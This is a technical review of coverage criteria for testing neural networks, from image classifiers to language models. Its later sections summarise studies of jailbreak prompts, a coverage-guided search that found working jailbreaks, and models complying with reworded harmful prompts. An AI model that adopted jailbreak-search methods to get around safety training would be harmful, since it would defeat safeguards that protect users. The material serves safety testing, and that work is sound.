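In a program, a programmer can point to the faulty statement. A network that mistakes a hundred sloppy fours for nines arguably has one problem, not a hundred, so the number of wrong answers can be a poor count of its faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who wrote *Black-Box Testing*, grouped the wrong answers in four steps:

1. They ran each network on its training and test images and collected every image it misclassified.
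2. They used VGG-16 to describe each of these images by 512 numbers, and added the correct class and the predicted class.
3. They compressed these descriptions into fewer dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
4. They ran HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions, and discarded the images that lay outside any such region.

Each cluster counts as one fault, and a suite finds the fault if it contains at least one image from the cluster. The six combinations of network and dataset had between 85 and 187 faults each.

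To check that the images in a cluster were misclassified for the same reason, they took the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. For each cluster, they added 85% of its images to the training set, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15%. The retrained networks classified 66.6% and 69% of these correctly on average, compared with 27.7% and 29.8% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore seem to capture shared causes, though imperfectly. Some of the improvement probably comes from retraining itself, because the original network got all of these images wrong by definition, and almost any newly trained network would get some of them right.

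For each of the six combinations, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They calculated the rank correlation between coverage and faults separately at each size, so suite size could not produce a correlation. That gave 30 correlations per measure:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity of the images | 30 |
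| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Top-k coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer, with k set to three here. Strong neuron activation coverage counts only activations above the range seen in training. The two surprise criteria measure how unusual a test's activations are compared with those from the training data, and divide that scale into buckets.

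The conclusion that coverage and faults are uncorrelated goes slightly too far. Of the 210 results for coverage criteria, 18 were significant and positive, while chance alone would produce about five. A suite of 60 points also cannot reliably detect a correlation much below 0.25. In the 20 settings that used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) or a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, the correlations averaged about 0.12 for k-multisection coverage and 0.09 for neuron coverage. A relationship of that size may be real, but it is too weak to help a tester choose between suites.

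These results do not directly concern the criteria built on interpretations, because Importance-Driven Coverage would not run on these networks and Neuron Path Coverage was not among the seven criteria. The experiment therefore leaves open whether either predicts the number of distinct faults in natural images.

### Diversity without looking inside the network

Geometric diversity, the measure that did correlate with faults, ignores the network under test. VGG-16 turns each image in the suite into a list of features, and these lists form the rows of a matrix V. The diversity of the suite S is

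G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shape is a square of area 1, so G = 1. For (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), it is a thin parallelogram of area 0.1, so G = 0.01. If two images have identical features, the shape is flat and G = 0.

In the same 20 settings, the correlation between geometric diversity and faults averaged 0.31. This is more useful than the correlations for coverage, but still modest. Ranking suites by diversity would account for about a tenth of the variation in their ranking by faults. Only 13 of 175 correlations between diversity and coverage were positive and significant, so more diverse suites did not generally have higher coverage.

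This result needs some caution because VGG-16 features determine both the diversity of a suite and the clusters that count as faults. A suite that is spread out in feature space might therefore include images from more clusters of any kind. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this by clustering the whole test set, including the correctly classified images. They found no significant positive correlation between the number of these clusters represented in a suite and the number of faults it found, which makes the problem less likely.

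Their fault counts are also harder to separate from simple counts of mistakes than the method suggests. In a suite of 100 digits, LeNet-5 makes about 12 mistakes. If its 85 clusters were equally large, these mistakes would fall into about 11 of them, so the two counts would be almost the same. Yet in preliminary experiments, diversity had no significant correlation with the share of misclassified images. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the clusters are very unequal in size.

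Finally, the correlations vary surprisingly little. With 60 suites per setting, chance alone should give them a standard deviation of about 0.12, but the standard deviation of the 20 values is about 0.04. It would also be unlikely for all 30 results to be significant if the true correlation were around 0.31, since many samples of 60 would fall short of significance. An independent replication would be worthwhile before anyone relies on the measure.

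### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined what happens when a tester deliberately raises coverage. They started each suite with 100 images divided equally among the classes, then altered the images with either the Carlini and Wagner attack or projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes an image in small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping the total change within a limit.

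They also added a penalty to the attack for concentrating a layer's activity in a few neurons. A larger weight on this penalty spreads the activity more evenly and pushes more neurons over the threshold. By varying the weight and other settings, they made 2,095 test suites for eight networks, which classified digits or photographs or steered a car. Every suite had 100 images, so size could not affect the comparison.

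They correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the test suites. Defect detection was the share of altered images that the network got wrong. Naturalness was how realistic the images were by two standard measures for generated images. Output impartiality was how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. It describes the test suite and is not a measure of the network's fairness towards groups of people.

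Harel-Canada and colleagues measured impartiality with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a population is divided among species. If p_c is the share of predictions that go to class c, and there are n classes, it is

J = −Σ p_c ln p_c / ln n

With ten classes, J is 1 if each class receives a tenth of the predictions and 0 if one class receives them all. If two classes receive half each, J = ln 2 / ln 10 = 0.30. A test suite with a low J leaves most of the network's possible classes untested, even if it contains many images.

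They obtained 64 correlations for each property and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7:

| Property | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage could make the suites less impartial. They started out perfectly balanced, but some classes activate more neurons than others, so alterations that raise coverage tend to push images towards those classes.

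The two strong correlations between coverage and defect detection, 0.76 and 0.75, came from one digit network under the Carlini and Wagner attack. A second digit network of the same type gave weak negative correlations at the same thresholds. A tester could not have predicted from a network's design whether raising coverage would help.

The negative correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection may partly reflect a weakened attack, so it does not show that covering more neurons makes a test less likely to fail. The attack had to change the network's answer and spread its activity at the same time, and these aims can conflict. Its average success rate was 65% without the added term, 53% with a weight of 1, and 35% with a weight of 100,000. The results are good evidence against raising coverage this way, but they provide little evidence on whether natural test suites with higher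 coverage contain more errors.

Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and do not call neuron coverage useless. They warn mainly against making it the objective of test generation. They also note that earlier work had found a similar lack of correlation between code coverage and defects in ordinary software, so the comparison with code never supported neuron coverage as strongly as it seemed to.

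### Neural coverage: measuring layers instead of neurons

Yuan and colleagues blame the choice of neurons as units, not the idea of coverage. Unlike a program statement that does not run, a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect the output. Neurons in a layer also vary together, and examining them one at a time misses this. Yuan and colleagues instead propose NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which uses the whole layer as its unit and has no thresholds or buckets.

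NLC uses covariance. For each test, take the difference between a neuron's activation and its average over the suite. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their differences, and the covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer of m neurons,

NLC of the layer = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

and the NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two tests give them the activations (0, 0) and (2, 2). Each neuron has a variance of 1, and their covariance is also 1. The four entries add up to 4, so the layer's NLC is 4/4 = 1.

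To show that NLC measures the diversity of a suite, Yuan and colleagues compared real test images with suites they considered less diverse. They picked 100 test images at random and made many copies of each with slight random noise. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, these were the increases in coverage beyond what the training data had already reached:

| Suite | Images | k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | NLC |
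|---|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 10,000 | 8.5 points | 1.03 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images | 10,000 | 27.0 points | 0.05 |
| Noisy copies of 100 images | 100,000 | 28.4 points | 0.47 |

NLC ranks the suites as the researchers expected, with the real images first. They conclude that the older criteria respond to the number of inputs instead of their diversity. For k-multisection coverage, though, noise matters much more than the number of inputs. Increasing the number of noisy copies tenfold added only 1.4 points of coverage, whereas noisy copies added three times as much coverage as the same number of real images. NLC also responds to the number of inputs, since its value for the noisy copies grew ninefold with suite size.

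NLC also rose when the suite contained inputs that caused errors. It was 1.0 for the ordinary test images and 8.6 for a similarly sized suite of adversarial versions of them made with PGD. Altered images that kept their original predictions scored only 0.20. Yuan and colleagues infer that NLC responds to faults and not merely to alterations. But there were only 1,000 of these images, and alterations that leave the prediction unchanged probably also change the activations less, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the errors.

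Their experiment on test generation better supports the claim that raising coverage is useful. They repeatedly altered 1,000 test images by changing the contrast, rotating, blurring or restyling them, and kept an altered image if it raised coverage and was still close enough to the original. Searches guided by NLC triggered the most errors on ResNet-50, ahead of random alteration and the older criteria. Random alteration skipped the check for closeness, which should have made errors easier to cause, so NLC's lead over it is stronger evidence. NLC can therefore guide a search well, whether or not it is a good measure of how complete a test suite is.

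### When coverage falls as tests are added

Kim and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that NLC should not count as a coverage criterion, because it breaks their principles that coverage should never fall as tests are added (monotonicity) and should not depend on the order of the tests.

The two-neuron layer shows how NLC breaks the first principle. The tests (0, 0) and (2, 2) gave an NLC of 1. Adding (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives a suite with every combination of low and high activations. Each neuron still has a variance of 1, but the two no longer vary together, so their covariance is 0. The NLC falls to (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, even though the suite now covers twice as many combinations.

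Yuan and colleagues knew that the value could fall, and they update it only when a new input raises it. This repair makes the result depend on the order of the tests:

| Order of the tests | NLC after each test | Final NLC |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) | 0, 1, rejected, rejected | 1 |
| (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) | 0, 0.25, 0.67, rejected | 0.67 |

Kim and colleagues shuffled complete test sets 20 times to measure how input order affects NLC. The lowest NLC was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.5% to 10.4% below it on ImageNet. These differences are modest but large enough to reverse a close comparison between two suites.

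NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot express it as a percentage. It is meant to account for every layer, but the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in the networks examined by Kim and colleagues. They recommend reporting each layer separately because the total mostly hides the other layers.

### Whether the suites were ranked correctly

In their review, Kim and colleagues also question the rankings that Yuan and colleagues treated as correct. Yuan's group assumed that real test images must be more diverse than noisy copies of 100 images, and that a more diverse suite must have higher coverage. Kim and colleagues argue that diversity depends on how one measures it, since two images that look alike to a person can produce very different activations.

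They compared the average activation patterns of suites made from 100 images with those of the full CIFAR-10 test set. The patterns differed clearly when the 100 images came from a single cluster. The difference was about 200 times smaller when the images were selected at random, as in the original experiment. By this measure, noisy copies of a random selection keep most of the full set's variety. However, matching the average pattern is a lenient definition of diversity, and a person looking at such a suite would still see only 100 scenes.

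Kim and colleagues object more generally to treating coverage as a measure of how many faults a suite reveals. A suite made up only of rare, difficult cases could expose many faults but leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so it should have low coverage. A criterion can therefore still show what a suite has left out even if its score does not rise with the number of errors.

They also tested the assumption that altered images are useless for testing if the network still classifies them correctly. They used a tool that plants artificial faults in networks to make 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them, and the altered images that were still classified correctly detected 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better, but they are evidently not a weak test suite. Kim and colleagues recommend using planted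 faults like these until someone compiles a good collection of real ones.

To compare coverage alone, they suggest a sequence of suites in which each contains all the inputs of the one before, so nobody has to judge which suite is more complete. But because the suites grow, this design shows how sensitive a criterion is to added tests and cannot establish that coverage predicts faults independently of suite size.

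### Importance-Driven Coverage and Neuron Path Coverage

Importance-Driven Coverage satisfies the two principles because, as in Neuron Path Coverage, a target that one input has covered stays covered when more inputs are added. Each target in Importance-Driven Coverage is a combination of clusters.

For both criteria, the guarantee holds only while the list of targets stays the same. Retraining the network or repeating the clustering changes the targets, so the same suite's coverage can fall. Two testers who run k-means from different starting points may also get different lists, and so different coverage for the same inputs. Publishing the list with the coverage figure would avoid this problem.

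The principles are also easy to satisfy. A criterion whose targets were the 256 possible brightness values of an image's top left pixel would be monotonic, independent of order and limited to 100%, but it would measure nothing about the network. Monotonicity also makes the problem of suite size unavoidable, because a suite always scores at least as high as any part of it.

Geometric diversity does not depend on the order of the images, but it has no fixed maximum, and adding a duplicate image to a varied test suite reduces it to zero. It therefore fails as a coverage criterion, although it was the only measure in the experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues that consistently correlated with the number of faults.

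## Neuron coverage in language models

Language models are much larger than the classifiers and speech recognisers in the experiments described so far. Researchers have nevertheless applied neuron coverage and related criteria to them, mostly without first investigating what the neurons do.

### One neuron, many activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention part adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward part then processes each vector separately. To write text, the model predicts the next token, appends it and repeats.

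A layer applies the same weights to every token, so a neuron has one activation per token instead of one per input. The tester therefore needs a rule for turning many activations into one verdict. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a prompt has four tokens:

| Neuron | Activations | Above at any token | Above at more than one token | Average above | Above at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
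| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | yes | no | no | no |
| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.7 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Coverage | | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last two rules give the same coverage, but each counts a different neuron as covered by the prompt. Researchers have used all four rules. *LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) defines one criterion by the first rule and another by the second. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses the last token of the prompt.

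A tester can also count a neuron separately at each token position, as Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) did in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*. In BERT, an early transformer, texts of up to 128 tokens give 128 × 768 × 13, or about 1.3 million, word-level neurons (the paper prints 0.1 million) and 2.4 million attention weights. To reduce these numbers, Sekhon and colleagues learned which words and word pairs matter for the task and ignored the rest.

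They used this criterion to drop redundant sentences from suites that test sentiment classifiers. The suites shrank by more than 60%, and the failure rate among the remaining sentences rose by 13.8 percentage points for BERT and 7.3 for its successor RoBERTa. But these figures use the best of ten filter settings for each type of test. Averaged over all ten, the failure rate rose by 1.6 points for BERT and fell by 1.9 for RoBERTa. At its best settings, the same filter without the selection of important words raised the failure rate by 13.5 points for BERT and 6.7 for RoBERTa, so the selection contributed very little.

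### Adding errors to a suite of texts

Ren and colleagues carried out the broadest comparison. They used encoder-only models, which read text (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), decoder-only models, which write it (GPT-2 and Llama), and T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. The six tasks were translation, summarisation and four kinds of classification: news topics, film reviews, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another. They counted the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts as neurons.

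Ren and colleagues compared seven criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong neuron activation coverage, NLC, a version of NLC that ignores inputs that would lower it, and Ji's causal coverage on three layers. They ran the first two at three settings each, which made eleven configurations in total. They left out Importance-Driven Coverage and Neuron Path Coverage because they considered relevance propagation impractical for testing and limited to classifiers, although four of their six tasks were classification. Causal coverage was therefore the only criterion they compared that starts from an interpretation.

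Their first question was whether coverage reveals errors. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy changed the model's answer (an adversarial example) and the other did not (noise). They then added either set to the originals. Coverage rose by these percentage points:

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise, adversarial | Encoder-only: noise, adversarial | Encoder-decoder: noise, adversarial |
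|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9, 4.1 | 2.4, 2.6 | 2.8, 3.0 |
| k-multisection, k = 100 | 3.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.9 | 4.2, 4.4 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6, 22.1 | 19.3, 19.8 | 20.8, 19.9 |
| Causal coverage | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.6 |

Harmless alterations account for nearly all of the increase. Ren and colleagues report the average advantage of adversarial texts as 0.28% in one place and 0.32% in another, but the average in their table is about 0.23 points across all eleven configurations. The difference is fairly consistent, since 16 of the 20 comparisons tested were statistically significant, excluding the two versions of NLC. But it is far too small for a tester to use. It also may not come from the errors, because an attack keeps altering a text until the answer changes, which may alter the text more than the noise does.

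### Diversity and balance

The second question was whether coverage reflects the variety of a test suite. Ren and colleagues followed a design that Yuan and colleagues had used for images. They compared the original texts with two suites made of altered copies of a small subset, one as large as the original suite and one larger. They expected the originals to have the highest coverage and the smaller suite of copies the lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation. (They report the total as 44 of 56, but there are 55 cases.) Most of the exceptions involved NLC or neuron coverage at a low threshold.

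Half of the expected order only tests whether a larger suite of copies scores higher than a smaller one, so comparing originals with copies at equal size is more informative. In BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 83.0% for the original texts and 65.7% for the copies. The originals also scored higher on k-multisection coverage. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, noisy copies of images added more coverage than real images did. The difference may be because averaging over tokens dampens the effect of a single changed word.

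For their third question, which they call sample fairness, Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts of one class, 5,000 texts of the same class, and 5,000 texts split evenly between two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. In Llama-2, boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%, so adding a second class raised coverage much more than doubling the number of texts did. This supports using coverage as a rough sign that a test suite is missing classes, though counting the predicted classes would be simpler.

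In 29 of 33 cases, the two-class figures match those for the original suite in the diversity experiment to three decimals. That original suite was balanced over all classes. Two of the four datasets have only two classes, but the others have three and four. Independent samples are unlikely to agree so closely, so the two suites may have contained largely the same texts.

### Searching for errors

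The fourth question was whether coverage helps generate tests. Ren and colleagues made 10,000 altered texts from 1,000 originals through small rewordings. The guided searches kept an altered text for further rewording if it raised coverage.

| Guidance | Altered texts that changed the answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
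| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

The 15 extra errors found using neuron coverage could easily be due to chance. The search guided by all three criteria together found 29% more errors than the unguided search. For translation and summarisation, a standard measure of output quality fell by 10.7% with all three criteria, compared with 7.1% without guidance, but the search took over two hours.

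Some of this advantage may come from reusing altered texts. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the unguided search altered only the original texts, while the guided searches also reworded texts they had already changed. The combined search accepts a gain under any of three criteria, so it keeps more of these texts and can accumulate more changes. A fairer baseline would also keep altered texts, but choose them at random.

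Xie, Song and colleagues included random selection as a baseline. On one set of factual questions, 86% of the tests guided by their any-token criterion led LLaMA2-7B to give an untruthful answer, compared with 60% for random selection. This is better evidence that coverage can guide a search. But some of their alterations deleted or inserted words at random, so some untruthful answers may have been responses to garbled questions.

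### Attention heads and uncertainty

*LeCov* also has targets beyond single neurons. An attention part has several heads, each of which gathers information from the other tokens in its own way and outputs a vector. Xie, Song and colleagues summarise the numbers in this vector by their mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided they are) and kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate). They divide the range of each summary into sections, as k-multisection coverage does for a neuron.

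Two further criteria divide the range of the model's uncertainty. One measures uncertainty by the average likelihood of the output, and the other by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability the model gives each possible next token. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and ln 2, about 0.69, when two tokens have half each.

To see whether the criteria respond to variety, they generated suites of 1,000 prompts from questions in one, two, three or all categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LLaMA2-7B gave these results:

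| Target | One category | Three categories | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active at any token | 90.8% | 95.6% | 99.6% |
| Neuron among the most active in its layer at any token | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32.1% |
| Skewness of attention heads | 9.2% | 9.9% | 19.1% |
| Entropy | 72.8% | 78.3% | 85.3% |

All the suites were the same size, so the increase is not just an effect of adding prompts. But the targets are hard to act on, because a tester who learns that a head's output has never had a skewness between two particular values still doesn't know what prompt to write. The any-token criterion is also nearly saturated, yet it guided the search best in six of eight combinations of model and dataset.

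### Ordinary prompts and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues had earlier studied jailbreak prompts, which are meant to make a model produce harmful output that it would normally refuse. They used four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters: OPT, Llama-2, Pythia and Gemma-2. Starting with 1,500 ordinary queries, they added 500 paraphrases of these, 500 plainly harmful requests or 500 jailbreak prompts. In the attention parts, coverage grew by the following percentages of its starting value, averaged over the models:

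| Criterion | Paraphrases | Plainly harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Top-k patterns | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
| Clusters of activations | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

The number of top-k patterns mostly reflects the number of queries. In Llama-2, 1,500 queries produced 1,500 patterns, much as nearly every photograph had its own pattern in *DeepGauge*. The average for NLC combines very different results, from 5.1% in Llama-2 to 108.7% in OPT.

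Neuron coverage separates jailbreak prompts from ordinary queries, and the size of the test suite does not explain the difference. When Zhou and colleagues replaced 500 of the ordinary queries with jailbreak prompts instead of adding them, neuron coverage still rose by an average of 10.7% in the attention parts, but it fell by 0.5% in the feed-forward parts. The difference between jailbreak prompts and paraphrases also shrank in the larger models as they generated more tokens.

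They used the difference to build a detector that classified queries by the number of active neurons in each layer. Its accuracy averaged 93.6% over three models, but with Pythia it wrongly flagged about 18% of the ordinary questions in TruthfulQA. A coverage-guided search for new jailbreak prompts found 32 that worked, compared with 12 for random selection.

A test suite is adequate if it leaves out no important kind of case. Coverage can distinguish two groups of prompts without showing that a suite is adequate, because the groups may differ in any way, including format. Coverage grew more for jailbreak prompts than for plainly harmful requests even in OPT and Pythia, which have no safety training to bypass. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreak prompts may be partly responsible. Five hundred such prompts could raise coverage even if they all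 exploited the same weakness.

In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added harmless prompts to suites of harmful ones, and coverage under neuron-based criteria rose by an average of 21.6% on one benchmark and 43.3% on another. Coverage thus increases when a tester adds unfamiliar material, whether or not that material tests the model's safety. An uncovered neuron also doesn't show which prompts are missing, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

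### Activation ranges and saturation

k-multisection, boundary and strong neuron activation coverage all require each neuron's range on the training data. Llama 3.1 learned from more than 15 trillion tokens, and running a model once over all its training text takes about a third of the computation that training took. Zhou and colleagues left these criteria out for that reason. The hidden states for only 8,000 queries filled 5.2 terabytes in their experiment. A tester could save storage by keeping just the lowest and highest activation of each neuron, but this would not save the computation.

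Measuring the ranges on a sample takes less computation, but the size of the sample affects coverage. Ren and colleagues mention samples of 1,000 and 5,000 texts. If the sample and the test suite each contain 5,000 texts from the same source, a neuron's highest activation is equally likely to occur in either, so about 50% of neurons will exceed their "normal" range by chance. If the suite grows to 10,000 texts and each is treated as an independent draw, the figure rises to 67%. In the classification experiments, strong neuron activation coverage averaged 48% for the original texts and 67% after the adversarial texts were added. The increase of about 20 points may therefore be largely due to the larger size of the test suite.

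Neuron coverage needs no ranges, but it saturates early. The 5,000 original texts covered 100% of BERT's neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.5, so a better suite could score little or no higher. Wei and colleagues found that their harmful prompts alone covered 99% to 100% of the neurons in three larger models. A higher threshold postpones saturation, but no single value suits every model. At 0.75, the same kind of suite covered 83.0% of the neurons in BERT and 37.1% in Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues set the threshold by hand, at 0.1 for OPT and 50 for Gemma-2.

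## Safety-related directions as targets: RACC

Wei and colleagues designed Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria (RACC, first posted as RACA) for safety testing, in which a tester checks whether a model refuses prompts that ask for harmful content. To keep irrelevant text from raising coverage, RACC measures a test suite's coverage of 64 directions in the model's hidden states instead of its neurons. They compute these directions from prompts that ask for harmful content.

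### From harmful prompts to directions

A direction in a hidden state is a list of weights, one for each number in the state. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a score, and researchers look for directions whose scores track a concept such as truthfulness. There is some reason to expect this to work for safety, because earlier analyses cited in *SALLIE* (2026), which presents a detector of malicious prompts, found information about harmful intent and refusal in hidden states.

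RACC finds its directions in four steps:

1. The tester collects a calibration set, which by default has 100 harmful prompts.
2. The tester runs the model on each prompt x, records the hidden state h(x) at a middle layer, and subtracts the average μ of all the recorded states.
3. The tester applies principal component analysis to these states and keeps the first 64 directions, v_1 to v_64.
4. Any new prompt then gets a score on each direction:

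f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) − μ)

Wei and colleagues do this for layers 15 to 18 of models with 32 layers and average the results.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and four calibration prompts give (2, 10), (4, 10), (6, 10) and (8, 10). Their average is (5, 10). They differ only in the first number, so the first direction is (1, 0). A new prompt with the state (9, 10) scores 4, and one with (3, 10) scores −2.

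Du and colleagues had used the same analysis on a speech recogniser, but with ordinary training recordings. In RACC, only the choice of prompts connects the directions to safety. The method takes little compute, because the tester needs one forward pass per prompt and no activation ranges from the training data.

### Six criteria

Three of the criteria have targets based on single directions, and three have targets based on combinations. These are the default settings:

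| Criterion | Target | What a prompt must do to cover it | Number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (SFC) | a direction | score above 5 on it | 64 |
| Top two (TKFC) | a direction | score higher on it than on all but at most one other | 64 |
| Intensity (FIC) | one of ten sections of a direction's calibration range | have a score in that section | 640 |
| Cluster (SCC) | a cluster of prompts with similar scores | lie nearest to its centroid | 32 |
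| Pair (PCC) | two directions | score above 2.5 on both | 2,016 |
| Boundary (CBC) | the outskirts of a cluster | lie nearest to its centroid, but more than 8 away | 32 |

A case with three directions shows how they differ. For simplicity, let the second criterion count only the single highest direction.

| Prompt | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | −6 |
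| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Only direction 1 scores above 5 on any prompt, so threshold coverage is 1/3. Directions 1 and 2 each have the highest score for some prompt, so top-direction coverage is 2/3. Prompt 1 scores above 2.5 on directions 1 and 2, which covers one of the three possible pairs, for a pair coverage of 1/3. Prompt 3 adds no coverage under any of these criteria. A fourth prompt with scores of 0, 3 and 4 would raise top-direction coverage to 3/3 and pair coverage to 2/3, but leave threshold coverage at 1/3.

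If the list of targets is fixed, adding prompts cannot lower coverage under any of the six criteria, and the order of the prompts does not affect it. The criteria therefore satisfy the principles that NeuraL Coverage breaks.

### Three principles and the suites that test them

Wei and colleagues require three things of a criterion for safety testing. It should ignore rewordings of prompts already in the suite, ignore harmless prompts (which they call invalid), and reward prompts that elicit harmful output.

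The first requirement is debatable. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 97 harmful prompts and 1,836 altered versions of them. Both models refused more than 95% of the originals, but automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to refuse the original and comply with an altered version. Moshood and colleagues warn that people must check these cases before counting them as failures. If even some are real, a close variant of a prompt can expose a failure that the original misses, and a tester would not want to discard that variant as redundant.

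To test the principles, Wei and colleagues used two collections of harmful prompts. SORRY-Bench has ten basic prompts in each of 44 categories, and the toxic part of OR-Bench has thousands of prompts in ten categories. From each collection they drew a plain suite at random. They then made four larger suites by adding one of the following:

- further prompts from the same collection
- rewordings of prompts in the plain suite, written by a language model
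- harmless instructions from a collection called Alpaca
- prompts from the same collection that the model had answered instead of refusing, which count as successful attacks

They also made suites of the original size by replacing some of the plain prompts with rewordings, harmless prompts or successful prompts. In one model, the number of distinct neuron patterns rises from exactly 200 to 250 in all four enlarged suites, so the plain suite apparently had 200 prompts and each enlarged suite added 50.

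### Harmless, reworded and successful prompts

The models were Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For comparison, Wei and colleagues used the five neuron-based criteria that Zhou and colleagues had found practical for language models. The figures below are percentage changes from the plain suite's coverage, averaged over the criteria and the three models:

| Change to the suite | SORRY-Bench: RACC | SORRY-Bench: neurons | OR-Bench: RACC | OR-Bench: neurons |
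|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add further prompts | +5.82 | +8.75 | +11.02 | +7.90 |
| Add rewordings | +1.74 | +7.77 | +6.74 | +21.65 |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.76 | +21.56 | +2.68 | +43.26 |
| Add successful prompts | +7.67 | +9.60 | +17.89 | +12.89 |
| Replace with rewordings | −7.00 | −0.60 | −8.34 | +6.73 |
| Replace with harmless prompts | −4.90 | +16.76 | −9.57 | +30.35 |
| Replace with successful prompts | +3.32 | +1.58 | +11.28 | +0.70 |

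On average, RACC ranks the suites in the order that the principles require. In each model, RACC and the neuron average differ most on harmless prompts, which barely affect RACC but raise the neuron average more than any other addition. A tester who judged a safety suite by the neuron average could therefore improve the result by adding many harmless prompts, such as cooking questions.

The 21.56% figure still exaggerates the difference, because it averages relative increases from very different starting levels. Neuron coverage was already saturated and rose by only 0.56%. Most of the average comes from three other criteria. One of them, top-k neuron coverage, rose by 28%, but from about 1%, so it gained around 0.3 percentage points. Even so, it rose almost four times as much for harmless prompts as for additional harmful ones.

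RACC's advantage for successful prompts is much smaller, and not every criterion shows it. On SORRY-Bench, threshold coverage rose by 5.01% with successful prompts and 5.18% with ordinary additional ones. Most of this shortfall comes from Vicuna, where the increases were 4.59% and 9.51%. Vicuna's average increase over all six criteria was 7.63% for successful prompts and 7.62% for ordinary ones. Replacing plain prompts with successful ones also slightly lowered average boundary coverage on SORRY-Bench. On OR-Bench, rewordings raised top-two coverage by 15.36%, slightly more than the 15.19% from new prompts.

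For Qwen, two of the six criteria had almost no room to increase, because its plain suites already had 99% to 100% threshold coverage and 100% pair coverage. The thresholds of 5 and 2.5 are absolute numbers, and Qwen's scores are apparently larger than those of the other two models. RACC, like neuron coverage, therefore has no single threshold that suits every model.

### Risk categories and filtering

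A suite could score well simply because its prompts look like attacks, so Wei and colleagues also examined whether RACC responds to the kinds of risk in a suite. They report that coverage is sensitive to the diversity of risk categories and to how well the prompts match the concepts under test. This evidence is more useful to a tester than the results for successful prompts, because the tester can add prompts for a missing category. But the prompts in both benchmarks already have category labels, which a tester can count without access to the model. RACC would be more useful if it revealed gaps that the labels miss.

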